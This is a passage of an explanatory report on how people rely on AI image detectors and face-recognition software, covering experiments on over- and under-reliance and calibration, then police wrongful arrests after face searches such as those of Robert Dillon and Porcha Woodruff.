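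Participants changed their answers more often when they had been less confident, when they were younger or more favourable to AI, and when the pictures looked realistic. This is weaker evidence of who relies on a detector than the researchers take it to be, because people have a reason to change an answer only when the detector disagrees with them. Realistic pictures caused more mistakes and so more disagreements, which could explain the higher rate of changes even if people were no more willing to defer. The same may be true of low confidence, if unsure people were wrong more often.

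Hive was always right in this study, so everyone who deferred to it improved their answer. The study can't show whether the same people would have deferred to a wrong verdict.

The best-known experiment in which a real detector made mistakes used video and is several years old. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), by Groh, Epstein and colleagues, compared ordinary people with the leading detection model of the time. In the second of its two studies, 9,492 people judged a video, saw the model's estimate of how likely it was to be fake, and could then revise their answer. People alone were right 66% of the time, the model alone 65%, and people who had seen its estimate 73%, according to figures in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022).

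A gain like that is possible only because people and the model made different kinds of mistakes. Two judges who fail on the same videos can't correct each other, just as a second detector trained on similar pictures adds little to the first. The model's inaccurate predictions also often lowered people's accuracy. *Is this real?* notes that the study included no still images and that some of its videos showed well-known politicians, which may have affected how well people did. A viewer who knows how a politician talks has evidence that a detector lacks, but an editor looking at an image of a stranger in a flooded ward has no such evidence.

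### Following too much and too little

Pearson and colleagues' participants over-relied on their cards in the strict sense, because the cards deserved no weight. But people who treated a good tool the same way would rely on it far too little. Participants judged 76% of the faces correctly when the card was right and 57% when it was wrong. If the cards had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have been about 74%, compared with 90% for someone who copied every card.

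There is probably more scope for under-reliance with ordinary pictures, because the researchers left out the hardest faces. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of real and AI-generated images and were right 62% of the time.

Following the tool when unsure and overruling it when confident makes sense only if people are less sure when they are wrong. In the face experiment, more confident people did better, but each person's confidence only weakly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers measured this separation with meta-d′, which is on the same scale as d′. If people used all the evidence behind their answers when judging their confidence, the two would be equal. Average d′ was about 0.9, but meta-d′ was 0.09 with human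 guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance. Pearson and colleagues call this a good understanding of one's own abilities, which seems too favorable given how far meta-d′ fell below d′.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 between confidence and accuracy among 1,667 people who judged portraits. They rated their confidence only once, at the end, so the figure shows that confident people tend to be better judges, but not that they know which of their answers to doubt. An editor who overrules a detector because a flood photograph "just looks real" is relying on a feeling that predicts accuracy poorly.

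The evidence on what people do is stronger than the evidence on how much it matters in a newsroom. Most of it comes from online panels, whose members judge strangers' faces and lose nothing by being wrong. Pearson and colleagues paid every participant £5 regardless of score. Zhou and colleagues' participants distrusted AI from the start, rating their trust in it at 3.61 out of 7, compared with 5.34 for other people.

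The use of invented tools also limits what these experiments show. People would abandon a detector that is wrong half the time within weeks if they learned the right answers. Participants in the two face experiments saw the verdicts in a single session, and Pearson and colleagues' paper mentions feedback only for three practice faces. The results therefore look more like someone's first day with an unfamiliar detector, or a reader trying a free one on the web, than a desk using a tool it has had for a year. Experiments on face matching and medical images, where the users are sometimes professionals, partly fill that gap.

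These participants also knew that some of the pictures were fake. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who had not been told to look for deepfakes were right about videos 51% of the time, 15 percentage points lower than the people in Groh and colleagues' study who were looking for them. An editor who opens a reader's photograph is probably more like the people who had not been told, at least until the detector flags something.

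## Why people miss the machine's errors, and what helps

A border officer who compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph is doing what psychologists call face matching. Software now does this more accurately than most people, so an officer who sees its answer mainly needs to notice when it is wrong. An editor checking a detector's labels also mainly needs to notice its errors.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report three online experiments with 243 people living in Germany. Participants saw pairs of men's faces, with clothes and background removed, and pressed a key for "match" or "mismatch". They received advice from FaceNet, an openly available face recognition program, which was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often, and the best tenth earned a bonus.

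In the last experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without help, 40 with the program's answer beside the faces, and 40 in two steps. In the two-step version, they answered first, saw the program's answer only if it disagreed, and could then change their own. The accuracy figures in the table are calculated from the proportions in the paper. The first row uses the first answers from the two-step version.

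| Who decides | Pairs the program got right | Pairs the program got wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Person, with the advice beside the faces | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Person, answering first and then seeing any disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |
| Program alone | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |

People judged the pairs of faces more accurately when they saw the program's answer than when they didn't, but no more accurately than the program alone. In every 100 pairs, they corrected 5.4 of the program's mistakes, accepted 2.1 of its mistakes, and overturned 5.6 of its correct answers. They therefore made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

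The program's wrong advice added few errors here. On pairs the program got wrong, people were wrong 26% of the time before seeing its advice and 28% of the time with the advice on screen, so most of the errors they missed were on pairs they would have misjudged anyway. The program's mistakes tended to be on pairs that people found hard. If people and the program had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on about 0.9% of pairs, but the actual figure was 1.9%.

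This evidence is limited, because the program got only nine of the 120 pairs wrong. In earlier face-matching experiments, which Kokje and colleagues review, wrong advice made people significantly less accurate than no advice. In one, by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), the program's answers influenced people who had been told to ignore them.

### What a person has to get right to improve on the tool

Someone who overrules a tool is in effect raising an alarm that the tool has made a mistake. Such alarms have a hit rate, the share of the tool's mistakes the person catches, and a false positive rate, the share of its correct answers the person overturns. The base rate is how often the tool is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, overruling raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrules are correct, which means:

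share of mistakes caught ÷ share of correct answers overturned > tool's accuracy ÷ tool's error rate

This gets harder as the tool improves. With the advice on screen, participants caught 72% of the tool's mistakes. The table shows how many correct answers a reviewer with that catch rate can overturn before doing more harm than good.

| Tool's accuracy | Ratio needed | Correct answers the reviewer can overturn |
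|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 31% |
| 90% | 9 | 8% |
| 92.5% | 12.3 | 5.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.7% |

Participants overturned 6.0% of the correct answers, just above the limit for a tool of that accuracy. With a tool that was right 99% of the time, they would have made the results much worse.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that the reviewer's answer is final. If a reviewer's doubt only leads to another check, doubting a correct answer wastes a few minutes, while catching a mistake may prevent serious harm. In the experiment, people disagreed with the program on about 11 of every 100 pairs, and the program was wrong on about half of those. Sending all 11 for a second look would have been worthwhile to catch 5.4 of its 7.5 mistakes. An editor who doubts a detector's clean result can likewise phone the hospital without deciding that the detector is wrong.

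### Why people are slow to notice a failing tool

Someone working with an accurate tool encounters few of its mistakes. Each block of 40 face pairs contained three mistakes, and a person can't learn much about a program's weak points from three examples, especially without knowing which ones they are.

*Interacting with fallible AI* tested whether people notice a tool getting worse. Its 131 participants classified 216 images with mock AI advice, some telling real pictures from AI-generated ones and others sorting geometric shapes into two types. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

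The first drop, from 90% to 75%, made no substantial difference to how much people said they trusted the advice. In a block of 24 images, it meant about six errors instead of two or three. Trust fell only after the blocks at 60% and 45%. When the advice improved, trust didn't recover, though performance returned to its earlier level and people again reported using the advice as much as they had at the start. (The abstract states that trust rose after the advice got worse, but the results, discussion and conclusion all report a fall.)

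A newsroom is therefore unlikely to notice from staff impressions that a new image generator has made its detector less accurate. Repeating a test on pictures whose origin is known would show the decline sooner. Staff might also keep reporting distrust in surveys after the supplier had fixed the problem.

People also react strongly to single mistakes. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators looking for security risks, or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classifier's labels for 14 images. For most participants, one label was wrong, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The researchers varied whether the mistake was serious or minor, and whether it came first, last or in between.

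Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.03 in the groups assigned a serious mistake and 3.27 in those assigned a minor one. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, and 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

It makes sense to care how serious a mistake is, but unless the tool is changing, a mistake on the fourteenth image is no more informative than the same mistake on the first. The effect of timing is also less certain than the averages suggest. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and differences between individual groups were significant only in the military scenario. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the evidence that timing and seriousness reinforce each other weakened (p = 0.08). They also measured what people said about trust, not whether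 people followed the next label.

Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by ordering a tool's results so that the last one is a success. A buyer watching a demonstration should therefore ask for counts of both kinds of error on all the images tested.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to have people decide before they see the tool's answer, because the first answer they see may pull their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Kokje and colleagues tried this in two ways.

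In their first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the program's answer. They did so on 27% of pairs, probably when they were unsure, and followed the answer more often than when it was visible from the start. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the program's mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers. Overall, accuracy was no different from when the answer was always visible.

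The two-step version in the last experiment scored 93.2%, against 92.3% for showing the advice from the start, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two-step version did worse on the pairs the program got wrong. In a two-answer task where advice appears only on disagreement, wrong advice can only do harm, because the person's first answer must have been right. And when a person makes the same mistake as the program, no advice appears to prompt a second look.

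Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This conclusion concerns how people responded when the advice appeared. Across all pairs, including those where their first answer already matched the program's, people ended up agreeing with the program slightly more often in the two-step version (91% compared with 89%).

The d′ measure shows how well people told the machine's correct answers from its mistakes, if agreeing with a correct answer counts as a hit and agreeing with a wrong one as a false alarm. In the pooled figures, d′ was about 2.1 with the advice on screen and 2.0 in the two-step version. So judging first made people slightly more likely to agree with the machine but no better at telling its correct answers from its mistakes.

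People can also hold too firmly to a first answer. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, analysed four studies of medical diagnosis in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions with AI advice. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but the benefit of the advice varied widely. Those reading MRI scans were strongly biased towards their own first answers, which limited how much the advice could help.

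Even so, having staff write down their own judgement first is useful because it gives the organisation a record of how often the person and the tool are each right. The organisation can't reconstruct that record if staff saw the tool's answer before deciding.

### Showing how confident the tool is

A tool could help people decide when to overrule it by showing a confidence score for each answer. Kokje and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, where 77 participants could request a similarity score for each pair. The program called a pair a match if the score was above 60%.

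People asked for the score on 20% of the pairs the program got wrong and 12% of those it got right, so their doubts were somewhat informative. But after asking for it, they were more likely to reject correct advice, and overall they did worse on pairs where they asked. The score may have been little use because it didn't show which features of the faces had produced it.

A confidence score is easier to interpret if it matches how often the tool is right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw a supposed AI's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own. The supposed AI's answers were right 70% of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 70% for one group, 80% for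 another and 60% for a third.

Most people didn't notice when the AI's percentages were wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. The AI's percentages still clearly affected their answers to the 30 photographs after the practice round. The table shows how often people adopted the advice and how much their accuracy improved between their first and final answers.

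| Average stated confidence | Adopted the advice, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Adopted the advice, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried to help 126 new participants by telling them whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and by giving them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

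Warning people that the AI was overconfident didn't improve their decisions. They followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy gain was not significantly different from that of people who weren't warned. They had begun to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence percentages, though the answers were as good as before.

The group that saw correct percentages gained the most in both experiments. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the scores instead of relying on users to correct for them. A desk that can't change its detector can replace the number on the screen. If a tally shows that 60% of the pictures scored above 90% were fake, staff could see "6 in 10 like this were fake" instead of "93%". Nobody in this experiment saw a corrected score of that kind, so its effect would need testing.

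### Explaining the tool's limits and asking people to be sceptical

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an introduction to a tool affects people's judgement of it. In the study, 418 people in Britain assessed an AI's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions, some of them melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

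Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples, three saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both, and the last also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. Ventura and colleagues then compared participants' ratings with how well the AI had performed.

Only the last introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched performance. The set of 15 cases a person saw mattered substantially more than any introduction. The match didn't improve as people worked through the cases, but 15 cases are few to learn from, and participants didn't have the correct diagnoses to compare with the predictions.

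Participants also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. The study recorded these ratings but not whether people would have accepted or rejected a diagnosis, so it can't show whether knowing the limits improves decisions. It suggests that a specific warning is more useful than a general introduction. For an image detector, the warning might be "misses most pictures photographed off a screen".

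A general warning to be sceptical and check everything did badly in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Half of the participants heard that the AI was very good but made occasional errors, and that they should use its advice. The other half also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Compared with an earlier session without help, the advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the group given neutral instructions and by 0.85 in the group given sceptical ones. The sceptical group benefited slightly less when the advice was right. It may also have been harmed slightly less when the advice was wrong, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The sceptical instruction seemed to help in only one of the four versions of the experiment.

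So the warning didn't improve discrimination, and hardly changed how often people accepted the advice. This may be partly because it appeared only once, before the task. The paper cites Bo and colleagues (2024), who found that a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance on a chatbot, and Metzger and colleagues (2024), who found that a disclaimer shown beforehand didn't change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. A line in a newsroom's policy telling staff to treat the detector with caution is more like a disclaimer shown beforehand than one that stays on screen.

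### Training people to judge pictures themselves

Another approach is to improve people's own judgement. Earlier training in spotting AI-generated faces often made people suspicious of real ones too. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), training raised accuracy on faces from an older kind of generator by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points. Written checklists without examples had no measurable effect in a study by Bray and colleagues (2023).

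Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute online talk and then judged 40 different ones. The talk used 57 example pictures to show five kinds of clue: impossible anatomy, an artificial style such as plastic-looking skin, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that made no historical or cultural sense. Seven of the examples were real pictures, some with ordinary flaws such as compression marks, to show that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake.

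Kamali and colleagues report that a training talk raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, but the paper's own figures point to a smaller gain, mostly on AI-generated pictures. They attribute the gain mainly to real pictures, which analysts recognised 14.2 points more often. If they are right, the talk would have avoided the usual side effect of training.

The researchers divided the pictures into two sets. Half the analysts judged set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The table gives the average scores implied by the paper's statistical model, which are rounded and could be off by a point or two.

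| Pictures | All, before talk | All, after talk | Real, before | Real, after | AI-generated, before | AI-generated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% | 67% | 71% | 78% | 87% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | 61% | 63% | 77% | 84% |

For each set, the analysts who had heard the talk scored about 5 or 6 points higher than those who hadn't. The paper instead reports a training effect of 9 points, which is the difference between two groups' improvements. The group that started with set A improved by 1 point (from 72% to 73%), and the group that started with set B improved by 10 (from 68% to 78%). But both groups had the same training, and a difference like this would appear if set A were easier, even if the talk had taught them nothing.

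In a like-for-like comparison, the gain was about 3 points on real pictures and 8 on AI-generated ones. The paper's separate signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups and so avoids the problem, is consistent with these figures. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Analysts also became slightly more inclined to answer "AI-generated", though that shift could be chance. A gain mostly on real pictures should have made them more inclined to answer "real".

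The talk therefore seems to have improved discrimination, which none of the other remedies clearly did. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained about 9 points and those with more than a year gained about 2, but each group had only about ten people. Some of the gain may also come from practice, because no group judged both sets without hearing the talk.

The analysts judged the second set right after the talk, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. Kamali and colleagues cite Guess and colleagues' (2020) study of Facebook's advice on spotting false news, in which an improvement in the United States didn't persist. The pictures came from generators in use around 2024, so a desk would need to refresh its training as generators change. It would also need to test whether staff still do better a few months later.

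The analysts had no detector, so the experiment also doesn't show whether training helps people catch a detector's mistakes. Training should help if it teaches people to notice what the detector misses. If people and software learn the same clues, they will tend to misjudge the same pictures.

### When a person and a tool beat the better of the two

A person and a tool do better together only if they make different mistakes and the person can often tell which of them is right. In the face-matching experiment, the mistakes were largely different. The participant's first answer and the program's answer were both wrong on only 1.9% of pairs, so someone who always chose correctly between them would have scored 98%.

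Participants scored 93% because they did not always choose correctly between their own answer and the program's. When the two differed, the program was right 64% of the time. Participants switched to its answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. This shows real skill at judging when to trust the program, but they still scored less than one percentage point higher than the program alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

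People added more in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the adviser was weaker. Participants could identify about 65% of the photographs without help, and the advice was right 70% of the time. With correctly calibrated confidence scores, participants' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, so they probably finished near 77%, better than they or the advice did alone. The deepfake video experiment described earlier had a similar result.

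Those gains are easier to achieve because a tool that is wrong 30% of the time gives a reviewer many more mistakes to catch. The city experiment may also overstate how well people and software do together, because Li and colleagues decided in advance which photographs the advice would get wrong. A real program tends to fail on some of the same images as people, as FaceNet did.

A human reviewer can also protect against a tool that stops working. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants had a d′ of 2.0 when the advice was 90% accurate, below the 2.6 or so they would have had by copying every answer, assuming the errors were evenly split between the two classes. In the middle phase, when the advice was right only 60% of the time on average, their d′ was 1.3 to 1.4, well above the 0.5 or so that copying would have given. An organisation that judges its reviewers only by results on an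 ordinary day would miss the benefit they provide when the tool fails.

Another option is to have the person judge without seeing the tool's answer, then combine the two judgements by formula. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained face examiner's similarity ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on the test. The person's judgement stays independent, and the formula can give more weight to whichever of the two has the better record. This method requires ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and enough past cases with known answers to set the weights.

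A picture desk can start with the pictures in its own test on which staff and the detector disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 pictures, and the detector is right on 20 of those. Always siding with staff would produce 20 mistakes on those 30 pictures, and always following the detector would produce 10. A sensible rule would be to phone the source whenever they disagree. That would take 30 calls for every 200 pictures, and the desk would still need another check for the pictures that both get wrong.

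## Police and face search: when a lead is treated as an identification

A detective who has footage of a stranger and nobody to ask about it can use a face search to get a name to start from. Police departments usually call that name a lead, meaning a person to investigate. In the cases below, officers treated the lead as an identification, though they had found nothing but a resemblance to tie the person to the crime.

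### From footage to warrant

Police search with a probe image, which is often a security camera still taken in poor light or from an awkward angle, and the person in it may be wearing a hat or a mask. The software returns a candidate list of similar faces. At most one person on the list can be the culprit, and if police have no picture of the culprit on file, every candidate is innocent.

An analyst then picks one candidate, or none. The analyst is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but the software has already chosen the faces that are hardest to tell from the culprit's. The order of the list may also sway the analyst. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of how American police use face search, cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match prints at the top of a computer's list.

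Next, a detective may show a witness a photo line-up, in which the candidate appears among "fillers", people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective can ask a judge for an arrest warrant. In the United States, the application must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the candidate committed the crime. The judge generally knows only what the detective has written.

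### Robert Dillon's "93% match"

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing police over an arrest that followed each of these steps. The details are allegations from his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), not findings.

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer took two phone photos of a computer screen showing the security footage. The man's face is blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera in both photos. Dillon's lawyers believe that these photos, not stills from the video file, were used in the search.

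The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The local sheriff's office has access to a shared Florida system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs. A collection that size will contain lookalikes from all over the state.

In December a sergeant at the sheriff's office ran the search. The investigator's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Such a score measures how similar two pictures are, not how likely they are to show the same person. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't pass on how many candidates the search returned or how the others scored.

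The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator replied that he was convinced it was Dillon, and left the call out of the case file.

In January 2024 the manager looked at six photographs and picked Dillon's, writing that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy on the night of the incident and hadn't seen or heard all of the man's exchange with the girl. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The investigator also asked for licence plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident and the days either side. The cameras hadn't recorded either vehicle in the county.

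The case was then inactive for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice. He left out the plate records, the phone call, the poor quality of the pictures, the distance to Dillon's home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon was arrested at home on 26 August, spent the night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint gives 69).

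Of the omitted facts, the plate records are weak evidence, because Dillon could have travelled in another car or the cameras could have missed him. The manager's remark that the man was a regular is much stronger, since hardly anyone is a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from home. It was also the easiest to follow up, by looking at footage of the man's earlier visits. Dillon's lawyers believe the investigator never looked at that footage or asked McDonald's for its records of the man's order.

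### Why a line-up can't confirm a face search

The search and the manager's choice both depended on Dillon looking like the man in the footage, though they seemed to the judge to be two pieces of evidence in the warrant application. If the software picks out an innocent man because he resembles the culprit, a witness who remembers the culprit is likely to pick him for the same reason.

When a lineup follows a face search, the fillers make a mistaken identification more likely. Police choose them to look like the candidate the software returned, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Washington Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell the difference. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

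Likelihood ratios, used earlier for detectors, show how much this matters. Suppose one search result in three is the right man, so the odds that a suspect found this way is the culprit are 1 to 2. Suppose also that a witness picks him 60% of the time if he is the culprit. If he is innocent, that chance depends on how he came under suspicion.

Suppose the innocent man came to police attention through a tip about his car, and looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do. A witness who can't find the culprit might still pick somebody 30% of the time, and the innocent man would be picked in a sixth of those cases, or 5% of the time. If the software chose him because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The table uses these invented figures and adds a third kind of evidence, unrelated to his face.

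| Evidence added to odds of 1 to 2 | Chance of seeing it if he is guilty | Chance of seeing it if he is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 33% |
| Witness picks him, suspected because of a tip | 60% | 5% | 12 | 86% |
| Witness picks him, suspected because of a face search | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 38% |
| Phone records place him near the scene | 80% | 2% | 40 | 95% |

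After a face search, the witness's choice raises the probability only from 33% to 38%. A detective who treated that choice like the one in the second row would put the probability at 86%. The witness may be equally confident in both cases.

If all six people looked as much like the culprit as the candidate does, a mistaken witness would be less likely to pick him. But finding fillers that similar would probably take another face search, and one of them might be the culprit.

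For the same reason, an officer adds little evidence by comparing the probe image with the candidate's photograph and judging that they show the same person. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. Detectives checked the match only by judging that Williams looked like the woman in the probe image.

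A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized", so detectives there couldn't have known how much checking the name needed.

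Police can also contaminate a line-up. In St. Louis, a face search picked out Christopher Gatlin from a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask. The victim, a security guard with a brain injury, told officers he remembered very little about his attacker. According to the Washington Post, he first leaned towards another man's photograph. A detective then suggested he picture both men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the case.

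Dillon's complaint counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after a face search, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. Because the count includes only wrongful arrests, it shows how the error happens but not how often. Calculating the rate would also require knowing how many line-ups after a face search led to the right person.

### Porcha Woodruff and evidence the software doesn't use

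Face search does not use height, build, tattoos below the neck or where a person was at the time of the crime. These facts are good checks on a match because a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to fit them.

Detroit police had such evidence when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for her supposed part in a January 2023 carjacking. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the victim had spent time with a woman before a man robbed him at gunpoint, and she later returned his phone to a petrol station with a security camera. The picture police took from the video wasn't sharp, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

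The search produced 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed them to Woodruff, a second analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. The next day the victim picked her from a line-up that used a mugshot taken eight years earlier. By then police had arrested a man driving the stolen car, who told them the woman in the picture was called Trinidad and that he was friends with her on Facebook.

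Before writing the warrant application, the lead officer read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. The officer had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video, and the application didn't mention this.

Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. The lead officer realised at once that Woodruff couldn't be the woman in the video, but a superior told her to question Woodruff anyway, and the officer believed she couldn't disregard a valid warrant. The officer failed to reach the prosecutor that day, and the magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left custody that evening after about ten hours and went to hospital with contractions. The court dismissed the charges on 7 March.

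Woodruff sued the officer and lost. A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge about something that mattered. Judge Judith Levy ruled that the tattoo didn't meet that test, because it could have faded or been out of the camera's view, and that nothing showed the officer had known about the pregnancy. She was deciding whether the officer broke the law, so her ruling doesn't show that the identification was reliable.

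The ACLU argued in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) that the face search had tainted the line-up. The judge didn't decide that question because Woodruff's lawyer hadn't adopted the argument, but she made clear that she didn't find the ACLU's points about the technology's limits unconvincing.

New York police overlooked an even more obvious mismatch. According to a 2025 New York Times article, a woman reported that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall had exposed himself to her. Police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 and whose phone had been about 12 miles away. He spent two days in jail. Williams told Cranmore (2025), in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, that the suspect was also 70 pounds lighter than him.

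The first search in that case worked as it should. The police unit that normally runs face searches found no match, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a complaint to the police department's inspector general. A few hours later, a search by a different unit returned Williams. The society doesn't know which photographs or software the second unit used. But repeating a search on other collections of photographs until a name appears makes it more likely that the name belongs to an innocent lookalike, and ignores the earlier failure to find a match.

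### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post asked police for their records to find out whether these arrests were rare lapses. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use face search, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments were too thin to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

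One police department's report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another department wrote that it had used face recognition software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. Even a match with a perfect similarity score can be wrong. In a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, a former guard swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The man arrested there had a driving licence in his own name, but the officer suggested that an accomplice at the licensing agency might have supplied it.

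The figure of 15 out of 23 is a count of departments, and it includes any department that made even one arrest on an uncorroborated match. The 23 are the departments that kept detailed records and agreed to share them, and those that keep none could well be worse. Not all the people arrested were innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, where the Post found four such arrests, one person pleaded guilty to theft and the other three cases were still open.

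The investigation is better evidence of what police do than of how often they get the wrong person. Most of the 15 departments had broken their own rules requiring officers to corroborate a match.

### Counting wrongful arrests

The published counts of wrongful arrests differ mainly because new cases keep coming to light. The Washington Post knew of eight in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists gave "at least nine" as of March 2026. That was already too low, because at least eleven people on later lists had been in the news by the end of that month. Yu and Wessler listed 14 after Kimberlee Williams's case became public in April 2026. Dillon's July complaint lists 15 because it includes Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office had held for nearly three months. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, put the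 figure at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

The lists also use different definitions. The Post's list includes Jason Vernau, and the ACLU's does not. Miami police arrested him over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer, and he had been cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500. He was innocent, so he belongs in a count of wrongful arrests that followed a face search, but not in a count of the software's mistakes.

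These figures are minimums, and the real number could be far higher. Nearly five years passed between Kimberlee Williams's arrest and the first reports of it. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), based on records of more than 1,000 investigations, found that many people arrested after a face search never learn that police used one, so they can't argue that the search was wrong.

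Most of the people on the lists are Black, including seven of the Post's eight. The higher false match rates described earlier would produce that pattern, but so would searching mugshot collections in which Black people are over-represented. Sixteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### The police case for face search

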